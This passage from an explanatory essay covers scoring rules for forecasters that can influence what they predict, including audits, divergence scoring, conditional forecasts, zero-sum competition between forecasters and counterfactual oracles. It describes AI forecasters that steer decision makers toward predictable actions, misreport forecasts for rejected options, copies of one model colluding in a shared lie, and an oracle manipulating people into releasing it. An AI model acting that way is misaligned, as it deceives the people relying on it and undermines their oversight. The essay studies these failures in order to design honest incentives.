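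Steep rules also don't stop forecasters from influencing the event by other means. On the table's scale, with K = 20, a forecaster who reports 0.9 receives about $60,000 more if the event happens than if it doesn't, compared with $320 under the Brier score. An engineer who could delay the launch she is forecasting would have far more reason to do so. If several forecasts would be accurate, the rule also pays the most for the highest one.

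### Why three outcomes defeat every proper rule

With more than two possible outcomes, a speaker can misreport the chances of some outcomes in order to change the chance of another. Suppose an incumbent faces two challengers, one well ahead of the other, and a forecaster thinks the incumbent will probably win and has a stake in that victory. If the forecaster reports that the challengers are level, the opposition may fail to unite behind the stronger one, which helps the incumbent. With a yes-or-no question, the forecaster has only one number to misreport, and the scorer can make the rule curve steeply as that number changes.

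To deter the lie about the challengers, the rule would also have to curve steeply in the direction that shifts probability from one challenger to the other, and it can't do this everywhere. Each possible forecast is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certain victory by each candidate. The expected score of each forecast, if it is accurate, is the height of a bowl-shaped surface above that point. The slope of the surface is the speaker's stake, and its contour lines join accurate forecasts with equal expected scores.

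When a speaker moves his report along a contour line, the penalty is large relative to his stake only if the line bends sharply. A contour that bends sharply all the way round is a small loop. But the contours have to cover the whole triangle, so some must be large, with long stretches that are nearly straight. The speaker can slide his report along such a stretch with little penalty, and he gains if this pushes the real probabilities uphill. Making the whole surface steeper doesn't help, because it multiplies the penalty and the gain by the same factor.

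Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove that, for three outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the error below a minimum that is roughly proportional to L when L is small. Splitting the question into several yes-or-no questions doesn't avoid the result, because the sum of the separate scores is itself a proper rule for the whole forecast.

With L at 0.4, however, the minimum error in the proof is only about half a percentage point, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The Brier score guarantees only that the error stays below about 33 points on the same measure. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect solution for three outcomes, but rules much better than the Brier score may still exist.

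### A fixed salary and an audit

Chan adds something from outside the scoring rule. If a client suspects that a financial institution has misreported an important figure, she can subpoena its documents. In Chan's model an audit is more likely to expose a large misreport than a small one. In a simple version, the event has an underlying probability p*, a forecaster who reports p fails the audit with probability (p − p*)², and failing costs him c. If the client also pays him by the Brier score and the real probability drifts towards his forecast with strength α, his best report is:

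p = p* + α(2p* − 1) / (2(1 − 2α + c))

As before, he reports 1 if this is above 1, and 0 if it is below 0. The table gives the results when α is 0.4 and p* is 0.7. The cost of failing is in the same units as the Brier loss, which is at most 1.

| Cost of failing the audit | Best report | Error after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.708 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.701 | 0.0005 |

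No fine, however large, brings the report to exactly 0.7. The gain from a small exaggeration is proportional to its size, while the risk of failing the audit grows only with the square of that size. Chan's result about symmetric strictly proper rules therefore still holds with audits. But most clients would accept an error of half a percentage point, so a heavy fine could work well in practice.

Chan's exact solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed salary k, whatever the outcome. His expected pay is then k − c(p − p*)², which is highest when he reports p*, however small the fine. The incentive to report accurately comes from the audit, since a constant score alone would reward every report equally. Because the salary doesn't depend on the event, the forecaster also gains nothing by sabotaging a launch.

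The solution depends heavily on what the audit can detect. In the model, the chance of failing the audit depends on how far the report is from p*, but p* is what the client hired the forecaster to find out. Chan acknowledges this and adds that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the right one.

An audit of documents is more realistic, but it tests only whether the forecaster believed what he reported. A forecaster on a fixed salary who faces only this test has no reason to do research, because a lazy guess passes if he believes it. Chan also considers it unclear how to impose the cost on an algorithm. A developer could subtract it from the reward during training, but finding out what the system believed would be harder, for the same reasons that it was hard to build an honest reporter for the diamond vault.

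The audit may also enforce a report that becomes inaccurate once it is announced. When the probability drifts towards the forecast, p* is the fixed point, so the report the audit rewards is still accurate after the announcement. In Chan's other version, confident forecasts push the probability back towards even odds. If p* is 0.9 and the forecaster announces 0.9, the real probability falls to 0.644. An announcement of 0.777 would have been accurate, but it would risk failing the audit. An auditor who wanted accurate announcements would have to compare each report with the probability after the announcement.

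### Scoring the divergence alone

Boeken and colleagues show how to make that comparison using only the outcomes. Under the Brier score, an inaccurate report can score better than an accurate one only by lowering the entropy, which means making the event more predictable. A score that contains only the divergence, (p − f(p))², gives no advantage for doing this, and the speaker's expected score is perfect exactly when p = f(p).

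In the example with α at 0.4, a claim of certainty lowers the expected Brier loss but raises the divergence, so a speaker scored on divergence reports 0.7. The scorer doesn't need to know the influence function or any limit on it, and the method also works with three or more outcomes. It requires that an accurate forecast exists, so it doesn't work for the epidemiologist whose every announcement makes itself inaccurate.

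No rule that scores a single outcome can do this. If the real probability is q, the divergence is p² − 2pq + q². The outcome y, which is 1 or 0, equals q on average, so it can stand in for q in the middle term. But it can't supply q², because squaring a 1 or a 0 changes nothing. Two independent outcomes can, since the probability that both events happen is q². The simplest divergence score is therefore the product of two errors:

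(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

On average, this equals (p − q)². For a larger number of outcomes n, let h be the share of events that happened. Boeken and colleagues' estimate of the divergence is then:

(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

This is the same product averaged over every pair of outcomes. Suppose a speaker gives a probability of 1.0 to each of ten similar events, and eight happen. The estimate is 0.04 − 0.16/9, or about 0.022. Averaging over the pairs gives the same result. The product is 1 if neither event in a pair happened and 0 otherwise, and this is true of only one of the 45 pairs, so the average is 1/45.

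The subtraction corrects for chance. Even if the forecast is exactly right, the share of events that happen will usually differ from it, and this adds q(1 − q)/n, the entropy divided by n, to the squared gap on average. With one outcome, the uncorrected gap is the Brier loss. With ten outcomes and no correction, a tenth of the reward for predictability would remain, which is enough to move the speaker's best report from 0.70 to about 0.72.

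The corrected estimate can be negative. If a speaker forecasts 0.8 and the event happens eight times in ten, the estimate is −0.018, but the estimate for an accurate forecast averages zero over many repetitions. Boeken and colleagues give a similar estimate for quantities such as rainfall. The logarithmic score has no exact equivalent, because its entropy contains logarithms of q, and the average value of an estimate based on a fixed number of yes-or-no outcomes can contain only powers of q.

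### Finding enough independent outcomes

At least two outcomes must follow the same forecast, because announcing a different forecast might have changed the probability. A hospital that gives many similar patients the same risk score has plenty of outcomes, but an election or a product launch has only one.

The score is right on average with only two outcomes, as Boeken and colleagues' simulations confirm, but it is then very noisy. For an accurate 50% forecast, the score's standard deviation is 0.25 with two outcomes, 0.037 with ten, and 0.008 with 46. A forecast that is wrong by 20 percentage points has a divergence of only 0.04, so ten outcomes often aren't enough to detect the error. Noise doesn't change the best report for a speaker who cares only about his average score, but it slows training.

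The outcomes also have to be independent. If the same storm can flood two neighbouring towns, the product of the two errors contains part of the entropy as well as the divergence, in proportion to the correlation between the floods. A correlation of 0.5 restores half of the reward for predictability, and a perfect correlation restores all of it, because the two towns are then effectively one event and the score is the Brier loss.

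A speaker who can affect individual outcomes could exploit this assumption. Suppose an engineer forecasts that each of ten machines will break down with probability 0.5, then makes sure that exactly five do. Her score is −0.028, which is better than the zero an honest forecaster would average.

A scorer who has only one-off events might pool different events that received the same forecast, but this is a much weaker test. If the government is certain to win five of ten elections and certain to lose the other five, a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance in each also scores −0.028, although every forecast was wrong by 50 points. The errors cancel because half the forecasts are too high and half are too low.

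Even with suitable data, divergence scoring does not reward forecasters for knowing more. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster says 30% every day. Another can tell the days apart, and correctly says 90% on a quarter of them and 10% on the rest. Their expected Brier losses are 0.21 and 0.09, but both have a divergence of zero. A reader's comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* imagined a "skill-free scoring rule" that might get honest predictions from a speaker with influence, and the name fits divergence scoring. The Brier score rewards a forecaster for lowering entropy, whether she does it by studying the weather or by changing it. Divergence scoring removes the reward in both cases, so a client who uses it needs some other way to make forecasters do their research.

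### An unpaid choice

Every fixed point has a divergence of zero, so divergence scoring doesn't reward a speaker for choosing one accurate forecast over another. In the bank run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all get a perfect score, so the newspaper's system neither gains nor loses by causing a run. Its choice then depends on something other than the score, such as a preference it acquired elsewhere. Acting on such a preference might reduce its reward under the Brier score, but not under divergence scoring, as long as the forecast it chooses is accurate.

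In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes removing this choice while leaving the influence in place. He imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 10%, 80% or 90% would be correct once announced, though 80% would be only precariously so.

Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities chosen by a rule fixed in advance. If readers narrow the set to any part of it and act on that part, the resulting probability must still be in the set. Every probability in the set must also be one that would result from readers acting on some part of it. Several sets may meet these conditions, so the rule selects the smallest, which Heitzig proves always exists.

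For simple questions and under a mild assumption, the answer is a range. One end is the probability if the system declines to answer, and the other is the accurate forecast it would reach by starting from that probability and revising repeatedly. If the startup would have a 30% chance without a forecast, and each revision lowered the figure until it settled at 10%, the system would report 10% to 30%.

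That range leaves out 90%, which could also have come true, although Heitzig describes a variant that includes every accurate figure. In either version, the system has to predict how people would react to many different sets, not just to single numbers. He notes that sets are difficult to elicit with proper scoring rules, so developers would have to build the rule for choosing a set into the system instead of training it with a score.

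## Forecasts of what each possible choice would lead to

A listener can change which forecasts she asks for instead of how she scores them. If a forecast affects events only through what she does, she can ask for a conditional forecast, which is a set of separate forecasts, one for each action she might take. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects global temperatures under various scenarios for air pollution. In the Covid-19 example, policymakers' response to any single number made that number wrong. But a forecaster can say that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and both statements stay accurate whatever the policymakers then do.

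### What the action has to capture

For this to work, the forecast must make no further difference to the outcome once the action is fixed. Boeken and colleagues write this condition as:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Here Y is the outcome, A is the action, and do(F) means that the speaker announces the forecast F. When the condition holds, the action is said to screen off the forecast from the outcome. There is then exactly one accurate conditional forecast, so the speaker can't choose among several as the newspaper did in the bank run example. An accurate forecast can exist without the condition, but Boeken and colleagues prove that no weaker condition guarantees one if we know only which variables may influence which, and not how.

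A forecast of what a choice would lead to can still affect the outcome if it influences more than the choice itself. Suppose a forecaster publicly predicts many Covid-19 cases if the government doesn't impose social distancing, and people who hear this stay at home even though the government imposes nothing. The number of cases without imposed distancing then depends on the forecast. The forecaster could make a separate forecast for each level of voluntary caution, but policymakers don't control that caution, so they would still have to guess which forecast will apply.

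Hidden information can also break the condition. Suppose half the patients in a group are frail, and the doctors can see which ones, but the forecasting model has no data on frailty. With extra care, 30% of the frail patients and 10% of the others die. If the model forecasts a high risk for the group, the doctors give everyone extra care, and 20% of the patients who receive it die. If the model forecasts a lower risk, the doctors give extra care only to the frail patients, and 30% of those who receive it die. The death rate among patients who receive extra care therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects patients only through their care.

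Hudson points out that describing actions too coarsely causes the same problem. A diner asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without specifying what she would order. If the forecaster says she won't enjoy one of them, she may go there anyway but order something cheap, and then not enjoy it. The forecast has influenced her choice of meal, but her options specified only the restaurant. Listing each meal at each restaurant separately would remove this influence, but the list could become enormous.

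Conditional forecasts also help mainly when the listener controls the action. The conditional warnings about the 405 Freeway were of little use to a single motorist, who couldn't control what half a million others would do and still had to guess how busy the road would be. Similarly, "If most depositors withdraw their money, there will be a run" is accurate but useless to a depositor who wants to predict whether the others will withdraw.

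### The forecast that nobody tests

Even when the condition holds, the speaker may have a reason to lie, because only his forecast for the chosen action can be checked against what happens. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010. In their example, a listener chooses between two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, and she takes whichever one the speaker forecasts is more likely to succeed.

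In Boeken and colleagues' version, the speaker is paid according to the Brier score. If he reports both probabilities honestly, she takes the better action, and his expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If he instead gives the better action a probability of 0.2 and accurately gives the worse one 0.25, she takes the worse one, and his expected loss falls to 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. Nobody tests the false figure of 0.2, because she doesn't take the better action. Any other figure below 0.25 would have given him the same expected loss.

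This lie is hard to catch by checking forecasts against events, because the only forecast anyone can check is exactly right. A definition of honesty that scores the listener's forecasts only against what happens also fails here, because the lie gives her an accurate forecast and a lower expected loss than the truth would have. Her false belief is about the action she rejected, and it has halved her chance of success.

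Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, avoids this problem if the listener always takes the action that looks best. Suppose there are only two outcomes, success and failure. The speaker can get the listener to take whichever action he likes by understating the others' chances of success. If he forecasts that action accurately, his expected score is V(q), where q is its probability of success. His interests match the listener's only if V(q) rises whenever q rises. But a symmetric rule gives an action that succeeds 25% of the time the same expected score as one that succeeds 75% of the time.

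The theorem assumes that the listener always acts on the forecasts and sees only the result of the action she took. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) attributes the failure to this combination, in which the speaker's report determines which outcome anyone observes.

### An intensive care unit with two forecasts

Hudson's intensive care example shows what conditional forecasts can and can't achieve. In that example, 90% of patients of a certain type die without extra care and 20% die with it, and the unit gives extra care if the forecast risk of death is above 70%. Suppose the model instead forecasts the risk both with and without extra care, and the unit picks the option with the lower risk.

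| What the model reports | Extra care? | Deaths per 100 patients | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single forecast of exactly 70% | No | 90 | 0.13 |
| A single forecast just above 70% | Yes | 20 | 0.41 |
| 90% without extra care, 20% with it | Yes | 20 | 0.16 |
| 90% without extra care, 95% with it | No | 90 | 0.09 |

No single forecast is accurate here, and the one that scores best leads to patients not getting the extra care. If the model gives two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, both can be accurate, and accurate forecasts would save 70 of every 100 patients. But a model that maximises its score would still forecast slightly worse results with extra care than without it. It would score better than any single forecast could, but as many patients would die as with the best-scoring single forecast.

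Here the model's only false forecast is for the treatment that patients don't receive. Its other forecast can also be false if the unit uses the forecasts differently. Suppose the unit gives extra care whenever the forecast risk without it is above 70%, and ignores the other forecast. An honest model reports 90%, the unit gives the care, and the model's expected loss is 0.16. If the model reports 70% instead, the unit withholds the care and the expected loss falls to 0.13, even though the forecast for the treatment patients received is 20 percentage points too low.

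Boeken and colleagues prove that for any nontrivial scoring rule that depends only on the outcome and the forecast for the action taken, some listeners will respond to forecasts in a way that makes a false forecast about that action score best. This is true even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and even if the listener always leaves some chance of taking each action. Divergence scoring removes the speaker's reward for making the listener predictable, but it does not test the forecasts for rejected actions either.

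### Choosing partly at random

A listener can choose partly at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being checked against what happens. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows how to combine this with a scoring rule.

Suppose the listener in Othman and Sandholm's example takes the action that looks better with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. This randomness alone doesn't make honesty the speaker's best choice. His expected loss is 0.244 if he reports honestly. If he falsely reports a probability of 0.2 for the better action, the listener will usually take the worse one, and his expected loss is only 0.203, even though she sometimes takes the better action and exposes the lie.

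Chen and colleagues therefore divide the score by the probability of the action the listener took. If she takes an action one time in ten, its score is multiplied by ten when she takes it. The probabilities cancel, so the speaker's expected loss is the sum of the losses he would have had if she had tried every action. Honest reports have a total expected loss of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. The false report raises the first term to 0.34 and leaves the second unchanged, whichever action she favours. He can still influence her choice, but he no longer gains by it.

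For a scoring rule to make experts strictly prefer reporting their true beliefs, the listener must have some chance of taking every action, including the worst. If two experts disagree only about an action that the listener will certainly not take, any given report earns both of them the same expected score. No scoring rule can then make each of them strictly prefer reporting his own belief to reporting the other's.

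In the intensive care unit, this would mean refusing extra care to some patients who need it. If the unit refused it to 1% of 10,000 such patients, about 70 more people would die. With a smaller percentage, fewer patients would die, but the scores would be more extreme. At 1%, the unit multiplies the score by 100 whenever it withholds the care, and at 0.01%, by 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the most a client might have to pay grows without limit as the chance of an action approaches zero. Hudson notes that the amount of data needed to train a model on such scores also grows without limit as actions become rarer.

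The listener also has to keep her word, even though she would do better to take the best action every time once she has honest forecasts. A speaker who expects her to do that has the same reason to misreport as in Othman and Sandholm's example. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) write in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that the method helps a decision maker understand her choice but prevents her from always acting on what she understands. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) analyses a client who designs the decision rule herself, and similarly concludes that the rule that serves her best gives the speaker a reason to misreport.

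Dividing by the probability of an action also requires knowing that probability. A computer program can choose with exact probabilities, but a doctor or a minister rarely knows how likely she was to decide differently. Boeken and colleagues consider estimating these probabilities from data, but the method requires estimates that are right on average, and it is unclear whether any would be.

### Paying the forecaster for results

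If the listener can say how much she values each outcome, she can pay the speaker accordingly and always follow his advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* describes a firm that hires an expert before a major decision. The firm could give him a fixed share of its value, and he would recommend whatever he believed would raise that value most.

A fixed share doesn't make the expert say how good his recommendation is. To find out, the firm can offer him shares at gradually rising prices. He buys them until the price exceeds what he expects a share to be worth, so the last price he pays reveals that value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from marginal cases, every payment rule that makes an expert honestly recommend the best action amounts to giving or selling him shares in this way.

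One example is the Brier score with a bonus of 1 whenever the event happens. An accurate forecast then has an expected score of q², where q is the event's probability, so the speaker is rewarded for making the event more likely. This is useful if the event is the success the listener wants. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the speaker expects a score of 0.25 if she takes the better action and 0.06 if she takes the worse. The score is equivalent to letting the speaker buy shares that each pay 1 on success. A forecast of p buys 2p shares for a total of p², and the last share costs exactly p.

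When the only outcomes are success and failure, an action's expected value is its probability of success, so the firm learns everything about the recommended action from this rule. With more outcomes, it learns much less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule can strictly reward the expert for reporting anything about the results of his recommendation beyond their expected value, such as the probability of a particular outcome, and still give him an incentive to recommend the best action. If the firm paid for accuracy about such details, he would again favour predictable actions. In their example, a good action has many equally likely outcomes and a bad one is certain to end badly. If the good action has ten possible outcomes, an accurate forecast earns 0.1 for it and 1 for the bad action, under a rule equivalent to the Brier score.

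Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution to this. If the listener knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ, she can set the speaker's reward to her own utility plus Δ times an accuracy score between 0 and 1. The accuracy term is then too small to make him recommend a worse action, but large enough to make him forecast the results of the best one accurately.

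Δ must be no larger than the true gap in expected value between the best choice and the next best. Suppose one investment has ten equally likely results with an average value of 0.52, and another is certain to yield 0.50. On a scale from 0 to 1, an accurate forecast earns an accuracy score of 0.55 for the first and 1 for the second. If the listener sets Δ at 0.01, the expert expects to earn about 0.526 from recommending the first and 0.51 from recommending the second, so he recommends the better one. If she sets Δ at 0.1, which exceeds the true gap of 0.02, he expects 0.575 and 0.60, so he recommends the worse one. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a listener might know the gap is large when she faces a bold yes-or-no decision, such as whether to have a risky operation.

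Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if the firm uses several experts, it must also bar them from selling shares short. An expert who sold short would profit if the project went badly, so he would have a reason to recommend a bad project.

The main drawback of these methods is that the listener must state her values in full. This may be easy for a firm that cares only about its share price, but Hudson argues that it is generally one of the hardest parts of making AI systems safe. He argues that this difficulty is the reason to want symmetric rules, which need no list of good and bad outcomes. Payment by results can also fail if an outcome changes what the listener values or her ability to report it.

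Such rewards also give the forecaster a goal beyond forecasting. Rewarding a model whenever a patient survives encourages it to recommend good treatment, but also to falsify the record of deaths if it can. AI systems that only answer questions were appealing partly because nobody would have to give them such goals.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution needs neither a statement of the listener's values nor random choices. The listener asks two or more forecasters for conditional forecasts, takes an action, and scores each of them by how much better his forecast was than his rivals'. For forecaster i, the score is:

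Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, y) − the average of s(pⱼ, y) over the other forecasters j

Here, s is a symmetric, strictly proper rule such as the Brier score, y is the outcome, and each p is a forecast for the action the listener took. The scores always add up to zero. She may also add an amount that depends only on the other forecasters' reports, such as a fixed fee.

With two forecasters and the Brier score, the first one's expected score is:

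(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The entropy no longer appears in the expression. Both forecasts are scored against the same outcome, so an action that makes the outcome easier to predict helps both forecasters equally and leaves the difference between their scores unchanged. The expression has the same form as the listener's gain G(m) from an event that the speaker can't influence, except that the rival's forecast replaces the one the listener would otherwise have made. A single outcome is enough to score both forecasts because they concern the same world.

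Neither forecaster can gain by lying about what an action would lead to. Suppose both know the real risks in the intensive care unit, and the unit uses the lower of their two forecast risks for each treatment. If both falsely say that 95% of patients die with extra care, the unit withholds it and both score zero. But if one of them instead reported the true figure of 20%, the unit would give the care. That forecaster would expect to gain (0.95 − 0.2)², or about 0.56, and his rival would expect to lose the same amount.

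Understating the death rate fails too. If one forecaster claims that only 10% of patients die without extra care, the unit withholds the care, which tests his claim. His rival, who reports 90%, expects to gain 0.64.

Hudson proves that this reasoning holds generally, provided the listener follows a suitable rule for combining reports. Whenever no forecaster can do better by changing his own reports, the listener takes the action she would most prefer if she knew the truth, and every forecaster reports accurately on that action. She can rely on the most favourable forecast for each action, as the unit does, or pick one forecaster at random and believe him. With two forecasters, a listener who maximises expected utility can also average their reports. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average far enough to expose the others, but Hudson shows that occasionally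 leaving a random forecaster out of the average fixes this.

A companion theorem shows that any symmetric rule solving the problem for every set of preferences the listener might have must be a zero-sum rule of this form. Developers therefore don't get the benefit of competition merely by training several forecasters separately, each for its own accuracy. Hudson concludes that the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

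The theorem is weaker for actions that the listener rejects. A forecaster doesn't gain by lying about them, but he doesn't necessarily lose either. If one forecaster reports a false risk for patients without extra care, his rival can punish him only by getting the unit to withhold that care. To do so, the rival would have to claim a risk below 20% when the real one is 90%. The rival's own error would then be larger than almost any he could expose. Under the Brier score, a false figure anywhere from just above 20% to 100% could therefore go unpunished. The unit would learn that extra care is better, but not how many lives it saves.

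The listener could remove this freedom by always choosing an action on which the forecasters disagree. Hudson doesn't recommend this rule, because even a trivial difference between two honest forecasters would make her take an action regardless of its merits. A better option is to choose at random among the actions she is willing to take, which gives forecasters a strict incentive to be accurate about all of them. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires her to take a disastrous action, so the unit would not have to withhold care from anyone.

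Zero-sum scoring also makes long lists of actions manageable, such as the diner's possible lunches. The listener can split the list in half, ask the forecasters what would happen if she ended up choosing from each half, keep the better half and repeat. A million possible lunches would take about 20 comparisons. With good enough forecasters, she would need only one. She would ask which lunch she will end up choosing, then compare it with all the others together.

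### A simulation with eight actions

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the true probability of each outcome. A simulated listener with random preferences used the forecasts to calculate each action's expected value, and was more likely to choose actions with higher values. Hudson trained forecasting models on the logarithmic score and included the effect of forecasts on the listener's choice in the training, so that the models could learn to exploit it.

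The first experiment compared ordinary scoring with two versions of zero-sum scoring. In one, each model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of a single model to produce two slightly different forecasts, then scored them against each other.

Models trained with ordinary scoring made the most accurate forecasts for the action the listener took, because they steered her towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, at which point the listener's results stopped improving. When a model's forecast for an action is poor, training rewards it for steering the listener away from that action, so the forecast has little chance to improve. With either version of zero-sum scoring, the forecasts for all eight actions kept improving, and so did the listener's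 results.

A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy reduced the steering about as much as ignoring the effect of forecasts on the listener, a method that resembles training on historical data. This was expected, since the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way. Competition between two different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further, and gave the listener better results. Its advantage was statistically significant over ignoring the effect, but not over competition with an identical copy. Hudson suggests that when two forecasts for an action differ slightly, the more accurate one gains if the listener takes that action, so training can return to actions the model had learned to avoid.

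The simulation was easier than the case the theorem covers, because the listener took each action occasionally and so tested every forecast. Hudson repeated it with a listener who never took actions of below-average value, and the results barely changed. They also held when the listener averaged the forecasts and when Hudson used the Brier score. Hudson did not run a comparable test with real decisions in this work, but names one as the next step.

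### Forecasters who know different things

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. An example from Chen and colleagues shows why this matters. Their example involves a market that pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast, but paying a forecaster for beating a rival has the same effect. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. One forecaster gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. A second forecaster agrees about B but knows that A's chance is actually 70%.

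If she is honest, the manager hires B. The forecasters agree about B, so she scores zero. She can gain from her extra knowledge only if the manager hires A. If the manager averages the reports, she can say 70% for A and 40% for B. This makes the averages 65% and 60%, so the manager hires A and she expects to gain 0.01. Nobody tests her forecast for B, because B isn't hired. This is the same lie that Othman and Sandholm describe, except that her motive is to be scored on the candidate she knows more about than her rival does, whether or not the outcome is predictable.

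A manager who relied on the more favourable forecast for each developer would be safe from this lie, because the first forecaster's favourable forecast for B would still count. But if the first forecaster had put A at only 50%, the second could claim 81% for A. She would be wrong by 11 points and he by 20, so she would expect to gain about 0.03, and the manager would again hire the weaker candidate.

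People usually consult several forecasters because the forecasters know different things, and those differences also make research worthwhile. If everyone knows the truth, every forecaster expects to score zero and nobody can gain by learning more. Hudson lists weakening the assumption as a task for future work, and notes that the models in the simulation stayed honest when their forecasts differed. However, those differences came from switching off random parts of one model, so neither forecast had the kind of lasting advantage on a particular action that the manager's second forecaster has.

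Using two copies of the same model comes closest to satisfying the assumption, but it makes collusion easier. Hudson's argument relies on each forecaster being ready to expose the other. Because the scores add up to zero, collusion neither raises nor lowers the forecasters' total. If both falsely condemn extra care, each scores zero, the same as if both were honest. They would need some other motive to lie, such as a preference about the outcome, and each would have to give up the 0.56 it could gain by telling the truth while the other lies. Two unrelated forecasters might find that hard to arrange, but two copies of one model could each expect the other to reason the same way and keep to the same lie. Training against a frozen copy doesn't teach collusion, since it treats the copy's forecast as fixed, but it doesn't prevent collusion between models that have learned to reason about each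 other. A developer therefore has to choose between similar forecasters, which may collude, and dissimilar ones, which may gain from what only they know.

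## Speakers with no stake in what their words cause

Zero-sum scoring removes a forecaster's reward for making events predictable, but only if a rival is ready to expose the forecaster. Other researchers have tried to design a speaker whose score or training never depends on what its own words cause, so that it would have no reason to use its influence, however much it had.

### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

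In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the pessimistic assumption that an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, has unlimited intelligence and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it from their control. Being released would earn it the highest possible reward, so an ordinary oracle would give that answer. Always switching the oracle off and throwing its answer away would remove its incentive to manipulate people, but also its incentive to answer well.

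Their "counterfactual oracle" has a reason to answer well but no reason to manipulate:

1. Someone asks a question, and the oracle produces an answer that nobody sees yet.
2. A random device erases the answer with some small probability, say 1%.
3. If the answer survives, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule.

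For a yes-or-no question, let ε be the probability of erasure and q₀ the probability of the event if nobody hears the answer. Under the Brier score, the oracle's expected loss from answering p is:

ε × [(p − q₀)² + q₀(1 − q₀)] + (1 − ε) × 0

The oracle can't change ε, because the device is random. It can't change q₀ either, because q₀ is the probability of the event when nobody reads the answer. The only term it controls is (p − q₀)², so its best answer is q₀.

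The influence function f doesn't appear in this formula. McCarthy's condition, that the forecaster can't influence the event, holds in every case that counts towards the score. Any strictly proper rule therefore works, with any number of outcomes. The oracle has one best answer even when several forecasts, or none, would be accurate if made public. An answer that tricked people into releasing the oracle would earn it nothing, because people read an answer only after its reward has been set to zero.

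The method requires questions that a machine can grade without help. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that "will this medical treatment work?" is a useful question only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. If 1% of answers are erased, the oracle would have to answer 50,000 questions to produce 500 graded answers, and people would lose those 500 answers, some of which might have been warnings.

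### An accurate answer about another world

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0 if nobody hears the forecast. If the public hears it, investors and customers react, and a company earns 70% of what it would have earned anyway plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise earn 6 therefore earns 4.2 + 0.6p after a public forecast of p.

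| Public forecast | Actual profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – |
| 6 (the oracle's answer) | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The oracle's error fell to zero on erased answers, but not on the answers people read. Every company whose forecast people read earns 30% more than the oracle predicts. More training can't correct this, because the oracle is built to predict what happens when its answer is erased.

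The oracle's answer fails the predictive definition of honesty as usually stated. Suppose an investor already expects a profit of 6. If the oracle had said nothing, she would have been right. After it announces 6, she still expects 6, but the company earns 7.8, so she is wrong by 1.8. The announcement counts as dishonest because it made her less accurate, even though 6 is what the company would have earned had the oracle said nothing, and the oracle had no motive to mislead her.

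The definition is more at fault than the answer, because the definition doesn't specify which world a forecast is about. The answer does fail to tell an investor deciding whether to buy shares what the company will actually earn. But if the operator labels it "profit if nobody hears this forecast", an investor who reads the label won't believe anything false.

Changing the definition in this way seemed to make honesty untestable, because once the speaker has spoken, nobody can observe what would have happened if the speaker had stayed silent. Randomly erasing some forecasts before anyone hears them partly solves this problem. The erased cases are a fair sample of what happens when nobody hears the forecast, so a developer can use them to check whether the forecasts are accurate on average.

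To get from 6 to 7.8, the investor still has to know how everyone else will react. The counterfactual oracle is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to intervene, like the policymakers in the Covid-19 example, than to someone who must plan around other people's reactions.

Silence can also affect what happens. If investors are used to a daily forecast and take a missing one as bad news, the oracle will correctly predict the profits of companies whose investors are worried.

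A related problem arises if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against. If the public then hears the second oracle's answer of 6, the company earns 7.8 in the cases that determine the first oracle's reward, so the first oracle's best answer is 7.8. With a third oracle in reserve, that answer would be 8.88, and it would approach 10.5 as more oracles were added. The first oracle's answer therefore includes the influence of all the others, even though no oracle gains from its own influence.

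*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a variant that doesn't lose any answers. The system learns a model of the world from real observations, then makes an altered copy in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would score best in the altered copy and displays that answer in the real world. Real people never see a blank screen, so the system has no direct evidence of how they would behave if they did. Holtman suggests using evidence from occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, which gave them as little information about the present question as a blank screen would.

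### Learning with the outcome held fixed

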